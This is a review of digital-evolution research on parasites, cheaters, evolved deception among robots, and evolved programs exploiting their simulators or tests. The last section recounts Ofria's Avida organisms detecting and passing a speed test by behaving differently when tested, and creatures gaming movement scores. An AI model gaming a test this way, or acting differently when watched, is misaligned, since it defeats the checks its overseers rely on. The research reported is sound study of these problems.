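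In Andrew Pargellis's Amoeba (1996), replicators were either already present in the random starting code or arose when imperfect replicators mutated. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention no parasites in Amoeba either. Barricelli's rows, filled by coin toss, therefore remain the clearest evidence that parasites do not require a human-written ancestor.

Cosmos is closer to Tierra. *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (Taylor, 1999) describes the system, which runs several thousand self-copying programs, beginning with an ancestor that Taylor wrote. The organisms live on a grid, collect energy tokens and can send each other messages. In one of several variations on this standard design, Taylor let organisms read their neighbours' code. His summary does not mention parasites, and he lists restricted ecological interactions among the problems with Tierra-like models.

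The 2024 experiments used BFF, an extension of the eight-command programming language Brainfuck. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the joined tape for a limited number of steps, and cut it in two again. Each program could read, run and overwrite its partner. The system didn't score the programs, and only the programs themselves could copy code.

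In 40% of runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. In runs of only 128 rounds, too short for much to develop beyond what was in the random starting soup, they took over in 3 out of 1,000. Replicators still took over when background mutations were switched off. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) weakened this conclusion in *BFF*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2024 paper. Using a direct test for replicators, they found that the first one appears in the soup after about 5 million programs on average. They then mutated programs at random, without letting them interact. At mutation rates similar to the soup's, this process needed only 0.5 to 1.9 million programs to produce a replicator when they weighted the random bytes heavily towards instructions,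 but 200 to 950 million when they left the bytes unweighted. Replicators can therefore arise without interaction, but mutation alone finds them quickly only if the experimenters choose the right mixture of bytes. Replicators still need interaction to spread.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a similar world in which programs that solve a polynomial problem get to interact more often, somewhat as Avida's organisms earn processor time. Replication and problem-solving both emerged from random code, and the programs still did all the copying.

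Replicators did not arise by themselves in every language tested. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write takes up 60 bytes. None appeared by itself in billions of executions, even in a variant of the language that allows a 25-byte replicator, though a hand-written replicator often took over the soup. Parasites need replicators as hosts, so the SUBLEQ soups provide no evidence about how parasites arise.

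### The systems side by side

| System | What organisms shared | Who did the copying | Parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barricelli's numbers (1953) | a row of squares, in which numbers multiply only near different numbers | the computer | arose, very common |
| Coreworld (1990) | memory and local energy | the programs | none in the 2024 account |
| Tierra (1991) | memory that all could read and execute | the organisms | arose routinely |
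| Avida, standard form (1993) | space, but no code | the organisms | Tierra's kind impossible |
| Amoeba (1996) | not described in the 2024 account | the programs | none in the 2024 account |
| Cosmos (1999) | a grid, energy and messages | the programs | none in Taylor's summary |
| Avida with parasites (2011) | space, and the host's processor time after infection | the organisms | researchers introduced them |
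| Computational Life (2024) | a joined tape for each pair | the programs | none reported |

Whether parasites arise depends more on what organisms share than on whether the computer or the organisms do the copying. Parasites have arisen under both copying arrangements, and standard Avida excludes Tierra's kind of parasite even though its organisms copy themselves. In Tierra and Barricelli's worlds, where parasites clearly arose, an organism could reproduce using something its neighbours supplied. The Computational Life soup also allows this, but parasites did not clearly arise there, so sharing cannot be the whole explanation.

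### The argument that parasites are inevitable

The biologists Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf and the physicist Mikhail Katsnelson have argued that a state without parasites is evolutionarily unstable, which would mean that a population of replicators cannot stay free of them for long. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) summarizes their argument for biological systems. Parasites emerge because it is easy to become one, and they persist because keeping them out completely takes too many resources.

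Parasites arise easily because there are far more ways to break a copying mechanism than to build one. An organism with a broken mechanism usually leaves no offspring, but if it can use a neighbour's mechanism, it can reproduce as a parasite. In Tierra, a single flipped bit produced the first parasite.

The paper argues, by analogy with copying errors, that no organism can have a defence that stops every parasite. More accurate copying takes more energy, and perfect accuracy would take an infinite amount. The paper holds that the same is true of immunity. Even a partial defence uses resources, so in a population that has got rid of its parasites, members that drop the defence reproduce faster, which leaves the population open to parasites again.

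Mathematical models of cooperating molecules support the argument up to a point. A hypercycle is a ring of replicators in which each helps the next to copy itself. In one of the models in *Formation and Destruction of Autocatalytic Sets in an Evolving Network Model*, the links between replicators change at random. Small rings form, but soon a change creates a parasite, which receives help without giving any, and the ring collapses. In the simplest example, the parasite gains more from its helper than the ring's own member does, and takes over the entire population. The equation tracks only shares of the population, so it does not show that this parasite has no other replicators left to help it multiply.

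Rings can also evolve resistance to parasites. *Mathematical Model of Evolution of Non-Degenerate Replicator Systems* (2026) puts a ring of five replicators together with two parasites. The parasites have a replication coefficient, which sets how much they gain from help, of 1.1, compared with 1 for ring members. The original ring collapses, but after 30 steps of evolution it withstands the parasites. When their coefficient is 1.2, the ring needs at least 55 steps. This is evidence that parasites do not always win, but the test is lenient because only the ring evolves.

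Parasites that arise do not always last. The review *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (2023) describes an analysis by Berezovskaya and colleagues of well-mixed populations, where any replicator can meet any other. They found that hosts and parasites can coexist stably if the parasites' replication depends only on the supply of hosts and not on the capacity of the environment. Avida's parasites come close to this condition because they live inside hosts and need no cells of their own. Tierra's parasites compete with their hosts for memory, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles. Barricelli's parasites often destroyed the hosts and themselves, so his worlds are much better evidence that parasites emerge than that they persist.

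Luís Seoane and Ricard Solé's work on "Turing parasites" examines what happens after parasites arise. In their model, hosts are simple machines that try to predict their surroundings, and parasites try to predict the hosts. Hosts that escape their parasites by becoming more complex can do well even though complexity carries a penalty. The model includes parasites by design, so it supports the idea that they drive complexity but gives no independent reason to expect them to arise.

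### Worlds where parasites did not arise

Not every evolving population gets parasites. In standard Avida, organisms replicate, vary and compete, but none can reach another's copying code, so losing their own is always fatal. To get parasites, Zaman and colleagues had to add a way for them to enter a host.

A defender of the inevitability argument could reply that Avida's organisms have perfect immunity only because the simulator provides it. A living cell has to build and maintain its own defences, and mutations can break them. In Avida, no mutation can breach the boundary between two organisms' memories, and no organism uses any steps to maintain it. This is a good reply, but it limits the argument to worlds where organisms have to protect themselves.

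The absence of parasites from the Computational Life soup is harder to explain, because programs there have no protection. One likely reason is that parasites would gain nothing by shedding code. Tierra's parasites multiplied faster than their hosts because they were shorter, but every BFF program occupies 64 bytes, however much of that it uses, so a program that sheds its copying code saves neither space nor time. Coreworld's replicators were only two instructions long, so they had almost no code to shed.

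The example replicator printed by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues has a loop that copies the joined tape, byte by byte from the beginning, into the far end. The rules imply that this loop will also copy other strings, though the researchers do not discuss this. If a string of inert bytes comes first in the pair, the instruction pointer runs through it into the replicator's loop, which then copies the inert string, in reverse, over most of the replicator. In the opposite order, the replicator overwrites the inert string. Since the order is random, neither has an advantage. Something like a parasite is therefore possible in this soup, but selection does not favour it as it did in Tierra.

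The researchers' measurements could also have missed parasites. The 2024 experiments detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compresses, which shows that many programs have become alike but not whether some depend on others. Knierim and colleagues run each candidate beside random noise and check that its copies still work after five rounds. A parasite would fail this test because noise almost never contains the copying code it needs. Researchers could learn whether parasites had no advantage or went undetected by letting programs vary in length and also running each candidate beside known replicators.

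## What do parasites and cheaters do to a population, and what keeps them in check?

The best measurements of what parasites do to a population come from Avida, where researchers could run many populations under the same conditions, with and without parasites. In Tierra, Ray had only one community with parasites and one without. Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations of each kind in Avida in 2011, and again in longer runs in 2014. Because they had added the parasites themselves, they could also remove them halfway through a run, stop them from evolving, or play back a recorded history of parasites to hosts that had never met them.

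### Host diversity

Hosts in these experiments could escape infection by switching among nine logical operations, because a parasite can only infect a host that performs at least one of the same operations. Escape was a large advantage because a parasite that took 80% of a host's processor steps left it running at a fifth of its normal speed.

In the 2011 experiment, the researchers sorted hosts into types by the set of operations they performed, and measured diversity with the Shannon index:

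H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of hosts that belong to type i. If k types are equally common, H equals ln k, so e^H gives an effective number of types. After 200,000 updates, H was 1.78 higher in populations with parasites than in those without (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 2.06), which means roughly six times as many effective types.

Parasites could raise diversity by favouring new types as mutation produces them, or by keeping existing types from dying out. In another set of runs, Zaman and colleagues separated these effects by switching mutation off after 100,000 updates and letting the populations settle for 100,000 more. Parasites still raised the diversity index by 1.15, equivalent to about three times as many effective types, so much of their effect comes from preserving existing types. The researchers suggest two reasons, which the experiment does not separate. Parasites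 may evolve to attack whichever host type is most common, which leaves rare types better off. Or resistance may slow hosts down, so that resistant hosts outcompete others only while parasites are plentiful.

The analysis leaves out nine of the 50 communities because their parasites died out in at least one version of the run. This makes the parasites' effect look larger, but not by enough to matter. Even if the parasites had had no effect in those nine, the average rise would still have been about 1.46, or more than four times as many effective types.

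### Harder operations without a reward

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) asked in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* whether parasites also push hosts towards more complex behaviour. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, NAND, and organisms have to build every other operation from it, so they defined an operation's complexity as the fewest NANDs that can perform it. NOT needs one and EQU, the hardest of the nine operations, needs five. The shortest program for EQU has nearly 20 instructions that must work together exactly.

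All nine operations brought in the same resource, so hosts gained nothing extra from performing a harder one, which took longer. Every population began with hosts that performed only NOT. After 500,000 updates, EQU had evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Hosts without parasites became slightly more complex, but only because they began at the lowest level of complexity, so drift could only increase it.

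A harder operation in Avida gives a host no general protection against parasites, so the evolution of harder operations is hard to explain as an arms race like the one in which cheetahs and gazelles make each other faster. A host that performs only EQU can be infected by any parasite that performs EQU, but not by one that performs only the other eight operations. The hosts' first new operation was also nearly always NAND, which is as easy as NOT, so hosts could have alternated between the two forever, with parasites following.

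Parasites accumulated operations, while most hosts performed just one. A host needs only one operation, and each extra one gives parasites another way to infect it. A parasite gains potential hosts with each extra operation, and parasites came to perform four or five on average. A host lineage that went back to NOT would therefore have met parasites that still performed it. The researchers call this the parasites' population-genetic memory, though it does not resemble recall. Four of the nine operations need at most two NANDs, so once parasites perform those four, hosts can escape only through operations that need three or more.

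The researchers tested this explanation by changing what the hosts faced.

| Treatment | What the hosts faced | Complexity the hosts reached |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | no parasites | lowest |
| Coevolution | parasites that evolved along with them | highest |
| Cure | coevolving parasites, removed halfway | between the two |
| Challenge | one parasite mutant at a time, for 50 rounds | no different from hosts alone |
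| Frozen | the mix of parasites from halfway through a coevolution run, unable to evolve | between the two |
| Replay | the changing mix recorded in a coevolution run, unable to respond to the new hosts | between the two |

The challenge treatment is the most informative. It kept the back-and-forth of defence and counter-defence but allowed only one host and one parasite at each step, so no varied population of parasites could build up, and the whole effect on complexity disappeared. The frozen and replay treatments had varied parasites that could not respond to their hosts, and part of the effect survived. Zaman and colleagues conclude that parasites must respond to their hosts for the full effect. The replay result is weaker support for this than it looks, because hosts drove the replayed parasites extinct in 30 populations and then had nothing to escape from. The frozen treatment gives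 stronger support, because parasites went extinct in only three of 49 populations and complexity still fell short of the full effect.

Another experiment started at high complexity, with hosts that could perform only EQU. Complexity fell at first, as hosts escaped parasites by evolving to perform easier operations, then settled at about the level the original populations had risen to. Without parasites, it settled much lower.

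Parasites also changed the hosts' genomes in a less visible way. The researchers took the most common host genome from the end of every run and tried every possible change to a single instruction. Changes that switched the host from one operation to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller, but still present, between pairs of hosts that performed exactly the same operations. The researchers use "evolvability" to mean this tendency to mutate usefully. It doesn't benefit the host itself, but the host's descendants escape parasites more often, so such genomes become common.

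EQU can also evolve without parasites. In an earlier Avida study, researchers gave organisms extra processor time for each of the easier operations and more for the harder ones, and EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The two experiments used different settings, so their counts of 17 and 23 populations can't be compared directly. The parasites' main contribution was to make a hand-written scale of rewards unnecessary.

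### Defences that cost speed

Avida's parasites copied themselves with their own code, so hosts could not keep them out by copying differently. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) uses Stringmol, a system in which parasites depend on other organisms' copying code, so changes to that code can become a defence. Stringmol's organisms are strings of symbols that move around a grid and bind to their neighbours. When two strings bind, they run as a program, and a replicator's program copies the string it is bound to. A parasite is a string that a replicator copies but that cannot copy the replicator in return.

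Each of 20 Stringmol runs began with 100 copies of one hand-written replicator, 65 symbols long. Short parasites arose on their own almost at once. Strings are copied one symbol at a time, so shorter ones are faster to copy. Twelve populations died out. The other eight were still going after two million time steps, and in most of these the strings and their reactions had grown longer in the second half of the run, although selection for fast copying should have made both shorter.

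In the run that the researchers describe in most detail, replicators first became shorter and then acquired a step that looks wasteful. Before copying its partner, the replicator rewrites itself with its own code, which leaves it unchanged. If copying takes one step per symbol, a replicator of 40 symbols copies another replicator in 40 steps and a parasite of ten symbols in ten, so the parasite multiplies four times as fast. Rewriting itself first adds 40 steps to each copy. This doubles the time to copy a replicator, to 80 steps, but increases the time to copy a parasite fivefold, to 50, so the parasite multiplies only 1.6 times as fast.

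In later replicators, execution passed to the partner string partway through the reaction and returned to the copying loop only if the partner contained an instruction that sent it back. Other copies of the replicator had this instruction, but the short parasites of the time did not, so they were not copied. They also stayed bound for a while in a reaction that produced nothing, which kept them from reaching less protected strings.

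New parasites with the password soon appeared. They were seldom descendants of the old parasites. Most were damaged replicators that had lost the ability to copy but had inherited whatever was needed to pass the current checks. The replicators then accumulated further checks, and three quarters of the way through the run only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic and the population was larger than ever. By then the defences slowed replicators down and brought hardly any benefit, so selection for speed simplified them away, and parasites came back.

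In Stringmol, replicators could turn into parasites, so each improvement in the replicators' defences was also available to the next parasite. The Avida experiments could not show this, because their parasites came from outside and no host ever became one.

The evidence that parasites caused the complexity is weaker here than in Avida, because Hickinbotham and colleagues had no parasite-free runs for comparison. They infer it from the evolved code, which makes the purpose of the checks fairly plain, and from the same kinds of slowing and checking appearing in all the surviving runs. Parasites led to complex replicators in fewer than half of the runs and to extinction in the other twelve.

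### When parasites do not make hosts more complex

Two recent studies used Symbulation, a separately written program that simulates hosts with other organisms, called symbionts, living inside them. Symbionts can be parasites or mutualists, which benefit their hosts. In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues first recreated the 2014 experiment, with parasites that took 75% of an infected host's processor steps. EQU evolved in 16 of 50 populations with parasites, close to the 17 in Avida. No population without symbionts got beyond operations as simple as NOT, even though those hosts went through more generations (about 11,600 on average, against 8,600 with parasites). Reproducing the result in different software makes it considerably more credible, though both programs use the same nine operations and the same matching rule.

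Hosts then received larger rewards for harder operations, from one unit for NOT up to 16 for EQU. With these rewards, every population without symbionts evolved an operation of complexity four or more, so parasites were no longer needed to reach that complexity. The parasites died out in 36 of the 50 populations. A host that moved to a harder operation both escaped infection and received a larger reward, so its descendants replaced the infected hosts before the parasites could evolve to infect the new ones.

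The effect of parasites also depends on how much harm they do. In *Saved by the Symbiont*, Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues had parasites make their hosts vulnerable to periodic stress, such as a heatwave might cause in nature. All operations earned the same reward. When stress came every 25 time steps and killed half or all of the hosts with matching parasites, hosts evolved the hardest operations far more often than when parasites did no harm. Stress that came every 200 steps and killed half of them did not have this effect. In a control that killed the same number of hosts at random, none of the three hardest operations evolved in any run. Heavy losses therefore do not produce complexity unless the deaths fall on hosts that perform the same operations as the parasites.

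Mutualists had the opposite effect under the same matching rule. In the study by Kelley and colleagues, a mutualist gave 75% of its own processor steps to a host that performed the same operation, so a host that switched to a harder one lost its mutualist. Mutualists kept hosts at the starting level in 48 of 50 populations, even when harder operations earned up to 16 times the reward. When the researchers removed the mutualists partway through, the hosts quickly evolved harder operations. The constraint also almost disappeared when the researchers doubled the rewards for harder operations, or when they let hosts perform several operations at once and so keep NOT, the operation they shared with their mutualists.

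The protection mutualists give their hosts can be worth the constraint they impose. In experiments by Johnson and colleagues, mutualists shielded their hosts from stress but kept them simple when stress was frequent or severe. Hosts without mutualists soon went extinct in the same conditions.

The claim that parasites drive complexity holds only under certain conditions. Hosts must be able to escape by changing the trait through which parasites enter, the parasites must be harmful and varied enough to make the easy changes useless, and no other pressure can already be pushing hosts in the same direction. The experimenters must also provide harder traits that hosts can evolve to escape. Avida and Symbulation offer nine operations arranged by difficulty. Tierra had no such graded set, and the resistant hosts that Ray tested there were one instruction shorter than the ancestor.

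### Whom to help

Unlike parasites, cheaters can arise only in a population that already cooperates. Tierra's cooperators relied on whichever organism was next to them, and a 27-instruction cheater exploited this by occupying the space between them. Cooperation would be safer if organisms helped only others that help in return or that carry the same genes for helping.

The biologist William Hamilton put the condition for the second kind of help into a formula. A gene for helping can spread if

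rb > c

where c is what helping costs the helper in offspring, b is what the recipient gains, and r is the genetic relatedness between the two. If help costs one offspring and gives the recipient three, r must exceed one third. Full siblings, at one half, qualify and first cousins, at one eighth, do not. The formula also explains why cheaters are dangerous. Any help that goes to organisms without the gene lowers the effective r.

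*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the formula with simulated robots that collected food and either kept it or shared it with their group. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots, and each robot was controlled by 33 genes that began with random values. The experiment combined five levels of relatedness within groups with five ratios of cost to benefit, and 20 separate populations evolved for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations. In all of them, the formula correctly predicted how related the robots had to be for sharing to evolve.

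The experimenters decided which robots were in each group, so the robots did not choose whom to share with. Organisms that do choose need a cue. In Avida, Clune and colleagues (2011) let several cues compete. Some organisms helped their kin. Others helped organisms that were genetically more similar to them than kin would normally be. Others had perfect information about whether the recipient carried the gene for helping. Biologists call this a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. Selection always favoured the most accurate cue available. MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic* quotes Robert Pennock, one of the researchers, as saying that populations that had been helping kin evolved to help genetically similar organisms instead.

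Kinship is an inaccurate cue because mutation turns some relatives into cheaters. An offspring that has lost the helping gene still gets help because it is kin. A strict test of similarity excludes more of these mutants. Even the green beard has a weakness when a generous and a stingy version of the gene produce the same beard, because the stingy version receives as much help and gives less. When all the altruists in the experiment shared one marker, selection did not increase the amount of help. Selection increased it stably only when any mutation that changed the amount of help also changed the marker, so that the marker matched how much its bearer gave.

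How strict a cue for recognizing kin should be depends on the kind of help. In a 2019 study by Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, whose abstract appears on the International Society for Artificial Life's Avida page, organisms could kill themselves for the benefit of others. Self-destruction evolved through kin selection alone. It was more beneficial when it released resources to nearby kin than when it injured non-kin. But releasing resources worked only within a narrower range of strictness about who counted as kin, presumably because food given too freely also feeds competitors.

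### Robots that mislead

Signals can help others, but others can exploit them, and senders can use them to harm those who respond. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which small colonies of robots searched for food in an arena that also contained poison. The robots could not tell food from poison at a distance, but they could light up and see each other's lights. The scoring did not directly reward signalling, yet colonies with lights performed significantly better.

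That result depended on who was competing with whom. When the robots in a colony were close relatives, or when colonies were selected as units, useful signals evolved. In some colonies robots lit up at the food and the others approached, while in other colonies they lit up at the poison and the others kept away. When unrelated robots competed individually, they tended to light up away from the food, sometimes at the poison, while the others were still drawn to lights. The colonies did worse as a result. A light at the poison could therefore warn robots away or lure them in, depending only on how they responded to it.

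Mitri and colleagues (2009) then studied robots that competed individually for one food source and hid what they had found. In the first generations the robots lit up more or less at random, but successful robots gathered at the food, so that area was the brightest and newcomers could find it by heading for the light. Robots that lit up less near the food kept more of it, and this behaviour spread, but concealment never became complete. As the lights became a less reliable guide to the food, fewer robots followed them, and robots gained less by staying dark. The populations settled at a point where the lights gave only a little information about the food's location, with much variation between individuals.

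Like "cheating", "deceptive" here describes only an effect on others, since the controllers were small evolved networks that turned sensor readings into movement and light. The experiments show that a channel built for cooperation can degrade without anyone breaking a rule or attacking it, because honest signals put their senders at a disadvantage.

### Cooperative genes tied to essential ones

Another defence against cheaters requires no recognition. Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013), in *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, studied organisms in Aevol, a system whose genomes resemble bacterial DNA more closely than Avida's programs do. Some genes run an organism's metabolism, on which its reproduction depends. Others make it secrete a substance that spreads to its neighbours and helps them. Secreting the substance reduces the organism's own reproduction,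 so a mutant that stops has an advantage as long as its neighbours still secrete.

The researchers first bred organisms to secrete heavily by rewarding secretion directly. They then removed the reward, imposed a fairly high penalty on secretion, and let the descendants evolve. Secretion fell sharply in every line, but much further in some than in others. Populations with the same ancestor ended up at similar levels, and the ancestor's starting level did not predict those levels.

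The position of the secretion genes did predict it. Two genes in Aevol can share a promoter, the stretch of DNA where reading begins, or they can overlap, so that the same stretch of DNA encodes part of both. If a secretion gene is tied to a metabolic gene in either way, a mutation that stops secretion will often damage metabolism too. The mutant benefits from not secreting but still reproduces worse, and its line dies out. Lines with more of these ties kept more of their secretion. Frénoy and colleagues checked this by making large numbers of mutants, and found that organisms with tied genes had fewer possible mutations that would cut secretion without hurting metabolism.

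They also started populations from ancestors that did not secrete at all. The secretion genes that evolved were tied to metabolic genes more often than metabolic genes were tied to each other, but only when secretion carried a large fitness penalty. This shows that the protection can evolve under pressure from cheaters, and is not limited to organisms that already had it.

### How well each check works

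Among checks on cheating, relatedness has the best evidence. The test of Hamilton's rule deliberately varied relatedness across 500 populations, and the signalling robots began sending misleading signals when the researchers removed relatedness and selected robots individually. In both experiments, the researchers assembled the groups. Clune's organisms had to rely on cues, so their protection against cheaters depended on how reliably the cue was linked to helping.

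There is reasonably good evidence that genetic coupling restrains cheaters, but it comes from a single system. The correlation, the mutants and the populations evolved from scratch all support this. Coupling slows cheaters down and preserves some cooperation, though no line kept its original level of secretion. It would be useful to know whether coupling works as well in a genome where one mutation can delete a gene cleanly.

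Resistance to parasites evolved in Tierra, Avida and Stringmol, and in 12 of the 50 long Avida runs the hosts drove their parasites extinct. But resistance may not last. Stringmol's replicators lost their checks against parasites once parasites were rare, and Avida's hosts became simpler after the researchers removed the parasites.

The evidence that local interaction keeps parasites in check is mixed. In earlier versions of Stringmol, any string could meet any other, and parasites could wipe out the population at any time. On the later grid, where strings met only their neighbours, replicators spread into empty space in waves and some could stay ahead of the parasites following them. But 12 of the 20 populations on the grid still died, and Hickinbotham and colleagues did not run the mixed and spatial versions side by side. Parasites and hosts also coexisted for very long periods in Avida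 and Symbulation, where offspring landed in random places. Unlike Stringmol's parasites, those parasites lived inside their hosts and could not push them out of their space, so a population may need local interaction only when its parasites compete with it for space.

Scarcity of hosts limits parasites everywhere, since a parasite that cannot find a host leaves no offspring. Whether the two populations cycle or settle depends on how much the parasites take. When Zaman and colleagues let parasites take all of a host's processor time, the populations rose and fell in cycles like those Ray saw in Tierra. When parasites took half, both populations settled at steady numbers. Of the 43 communities that still had parasites when mutation stopped, only one lost them in the next 100,000 updates. But scarcity takes effect only after the hosts have declined, which can be too late to save either population.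 In Barricelli's worlds and in most of the Stringmol runs, the hosts ran out before scarcity could check the parasites.

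## How do evolving programs find loopholes in their simulator or test?

Parasites and cheaters exploit other organisms. Evolving programs can also exploit the simulator they run in, or the test that decides which of them reproduce. For years, researchers in digital evolution passed on stories of such exploits mostly by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues collected them in a 2018 preprint, which the journal *Artificial Life* published in 2020.

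### Thirty-two anecdotes

Lehman and two fellow organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone who contributed to a chosen submission became a co-author, so the paper has more than fifty.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its anecdotes into four groups: scores that rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted, bugs revealed when programs exploited them, valid solutions nobody expected, and results that resemble something in nature, such as Tierra's parasites.

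It is not always clear whether a program has found an exploit or a clever solution. Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, in case a leg broke. Their software searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. In one gait that evolved, the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground. The team had assumed that no such gait could exist. The organisers count this as a valid solution, presumably because the robot does walk.

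The collection is good evidence that loopholes turn up in many kinds of system, including some that people thought they knew well. In one case, an evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that completes the first level without starting the next. The platforms then blink and the player gains points for as long as the game runs. This exploit earned nearly a million points, compared with about 24,000 for the previous state of the art. People had played the game for decades, but even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

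The collection can't be used to estimate how often loopholes occur, because the organisers did not ask how many experiments ran without one. People replied because they had a good story, and the organisers picked the best, which overrepresents loopholes. Other biases underrepresent them. Journal articles usually report only the final, successful experiments, so many exploits go unrecorded, and exploits that nobody notices can't be reported.

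Lehman and colleagues take the number and variety of the anecdotes as a sign that such surprises are common, and think the most common kind is probably a score that selects for the wrong thing. Given their combined experience, they may well be right, but the anecdotes do not establish this. They propose a survey of practitioners, and acknowledge that it would still rely on self-reports.

### The organisms that played dead

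Charles Ofria, who directed the Michigan State University laboratory that worked on Avida, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can do better under such conditions if its members copy themselves faster, by performing the operations that Avida rewards with processor time, or if their genomes become robust, so that mutations do less damage. Ofria wanted to study robustness by itself, so he tried to stop the organisms from getting faster.

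He set Avida to pause after each mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system removed it. This should have kept copying speeds from ever rising, but after holding steady at first, they began to rise.

In the main population, organisms read varying numbers from their surroundings, but Ofria supplied the same numbers in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they read those numbers. The rule removed only mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, so an organism that did not copy itself passed. Back in the population, it read other numbers and copied itself faster than its parent had.

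The ability to recognise a test could have evolved from something much simpler. Suppose that several mutants are faster than their parents, and that in one of them the improvement happens to fail on the numbers in the test. Ofria's rule removes all the others and keeps that one, so it favours improvements that depend on the input. This is only a plausible route, since Lehman and colleagues do not describe the code the organisms evolved.

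Ofria had told the story years earlier to the science magazine Discover (2005). In that version, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they met the test inputs, whereas in the later one they stopped copying themselves. Either response would pass the test, because an organism that processes no numbers earns no extra processor time and so looks no faster than its ancestors. The main events are the same in both versions, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the finer details. In the magazine, Ofria has the organisms say "Let's play dead", but they had no concept of a test or of death, and their code just handled some numbers differently from others.

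Ofria next drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the main population's inputs, so the organisms could no longer distinguish the test from the main population. This helped, but speeds kept rising. The organisms now used the random inputs to perform the rewarded operations only some of the time. One that performed an operation half the time had an even chance of skipping it during the test and so appearing no faster than its parent.

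A hypothetical example shows why this strategy can pass a single test. Suppose ordinary organisms double in number every day, and performing a rewarded operation makes an organism copy itself twice as fast. A mutant that always performs the operation always fails the test, but one that performs it half the time passes half the time. If it passes, its descendants double 1.5 times a day on average.

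If a population starts with 100 ordinary organisms and 100 of these half-time mutants, the test removes 50 of the mutants. It reduces the lineage only once, because Ofria tested organisms only when they had mutated, so exact copies of the surviving 50 are never tested. If no others die, after two days the ordinary organisms have doubled twice and the survivors three times, which makes 400 of each. After ten days there are 102,400 ordinary organisms and about 1.6 million descendants of the mutants.

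In the same example, testing every newborn would stop organisms that perform the operation half the time, but not those that perform it a fifth of the time. The latter copy themselves 1.2 times a day and lose a fifth of their offspring to the test. Each round of copying multiplies their numbers by 1.8, so they grow by a factor of 1.8^1.2, or about 2.02, each day. They slowly take over from the ordinary organisms, which only double.

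Ofria's third attempt worked. He tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because he measured speed in the population itself, an organism couldn't benefit from replicating faster without being detected. In 2005 he told Discover that he could control anything in Avida "except I can't get them to stop adapting", so he either found this fix later or left it out of the interview.

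### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, together with the small networks that controlled their joints. To get creatures to move over land, he scored each one by its average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

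Falling over scores well under this rule. If a pole ten metres tall topples without its foot slipping, its centre moves five metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over the ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. A single mutation can make a block longer, whereas walking requires several joints to move in time.

Sims prevented this by letting every creature collapse before he measured its speed. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Height then gave no advantage, and the fix appears to have worked, as his later creatures crawled, hopped and shuffled.

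Peter Krcah had less success when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but also a few tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, so that a tower standing still would earn nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were almost ten times better. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as it turned over.

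Lehman and colleagues do not report a third version of Krcah's score. Measuring the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment would probably have ruled out both tricks, because a tower's base never leaves the ground, and the pole's head is near the floor by the time its foot is in the air.

Sims and Krcah contributed their cases to a collection of surprises, so those cases do not show how routine the problem is. An ordinary research report, Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, is more useful for that. It describes how they rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000, using desktop computers and a commercial physics engine. When they scored swimmers by how far the centre of mass moved, the winners were often creatures that pushed once and then drifted to a halt. These creatures beat the random bodies of the early generations,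 and in many runs the population then got stuck, apparently because no easy mutations led from one push to repeated pushes.

Like Sims, Taylor and Massey tried giving more weight to movement late in the test. This helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. In other runs the creatures started out folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey also tried scoring the body part that had moved least. They concluded that whatever score they chose, the creatures often seemed able to do well on it without behaving as hoped. They thought a careful enough score could presumably rule out every unwanted behaviour, but they had wanted to describe the goal in simple terms and have the software produce the creatures.

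### Errors in the simulated physics

Even a score that measures the right thing can reward the wrong behavior if the simulator gets the physics wrong. Simulators move time forward in small steps. Sims at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well for ordinary movements, but errors can accumulate when something moves fast. Some of his swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The errors gave them free energy, which propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

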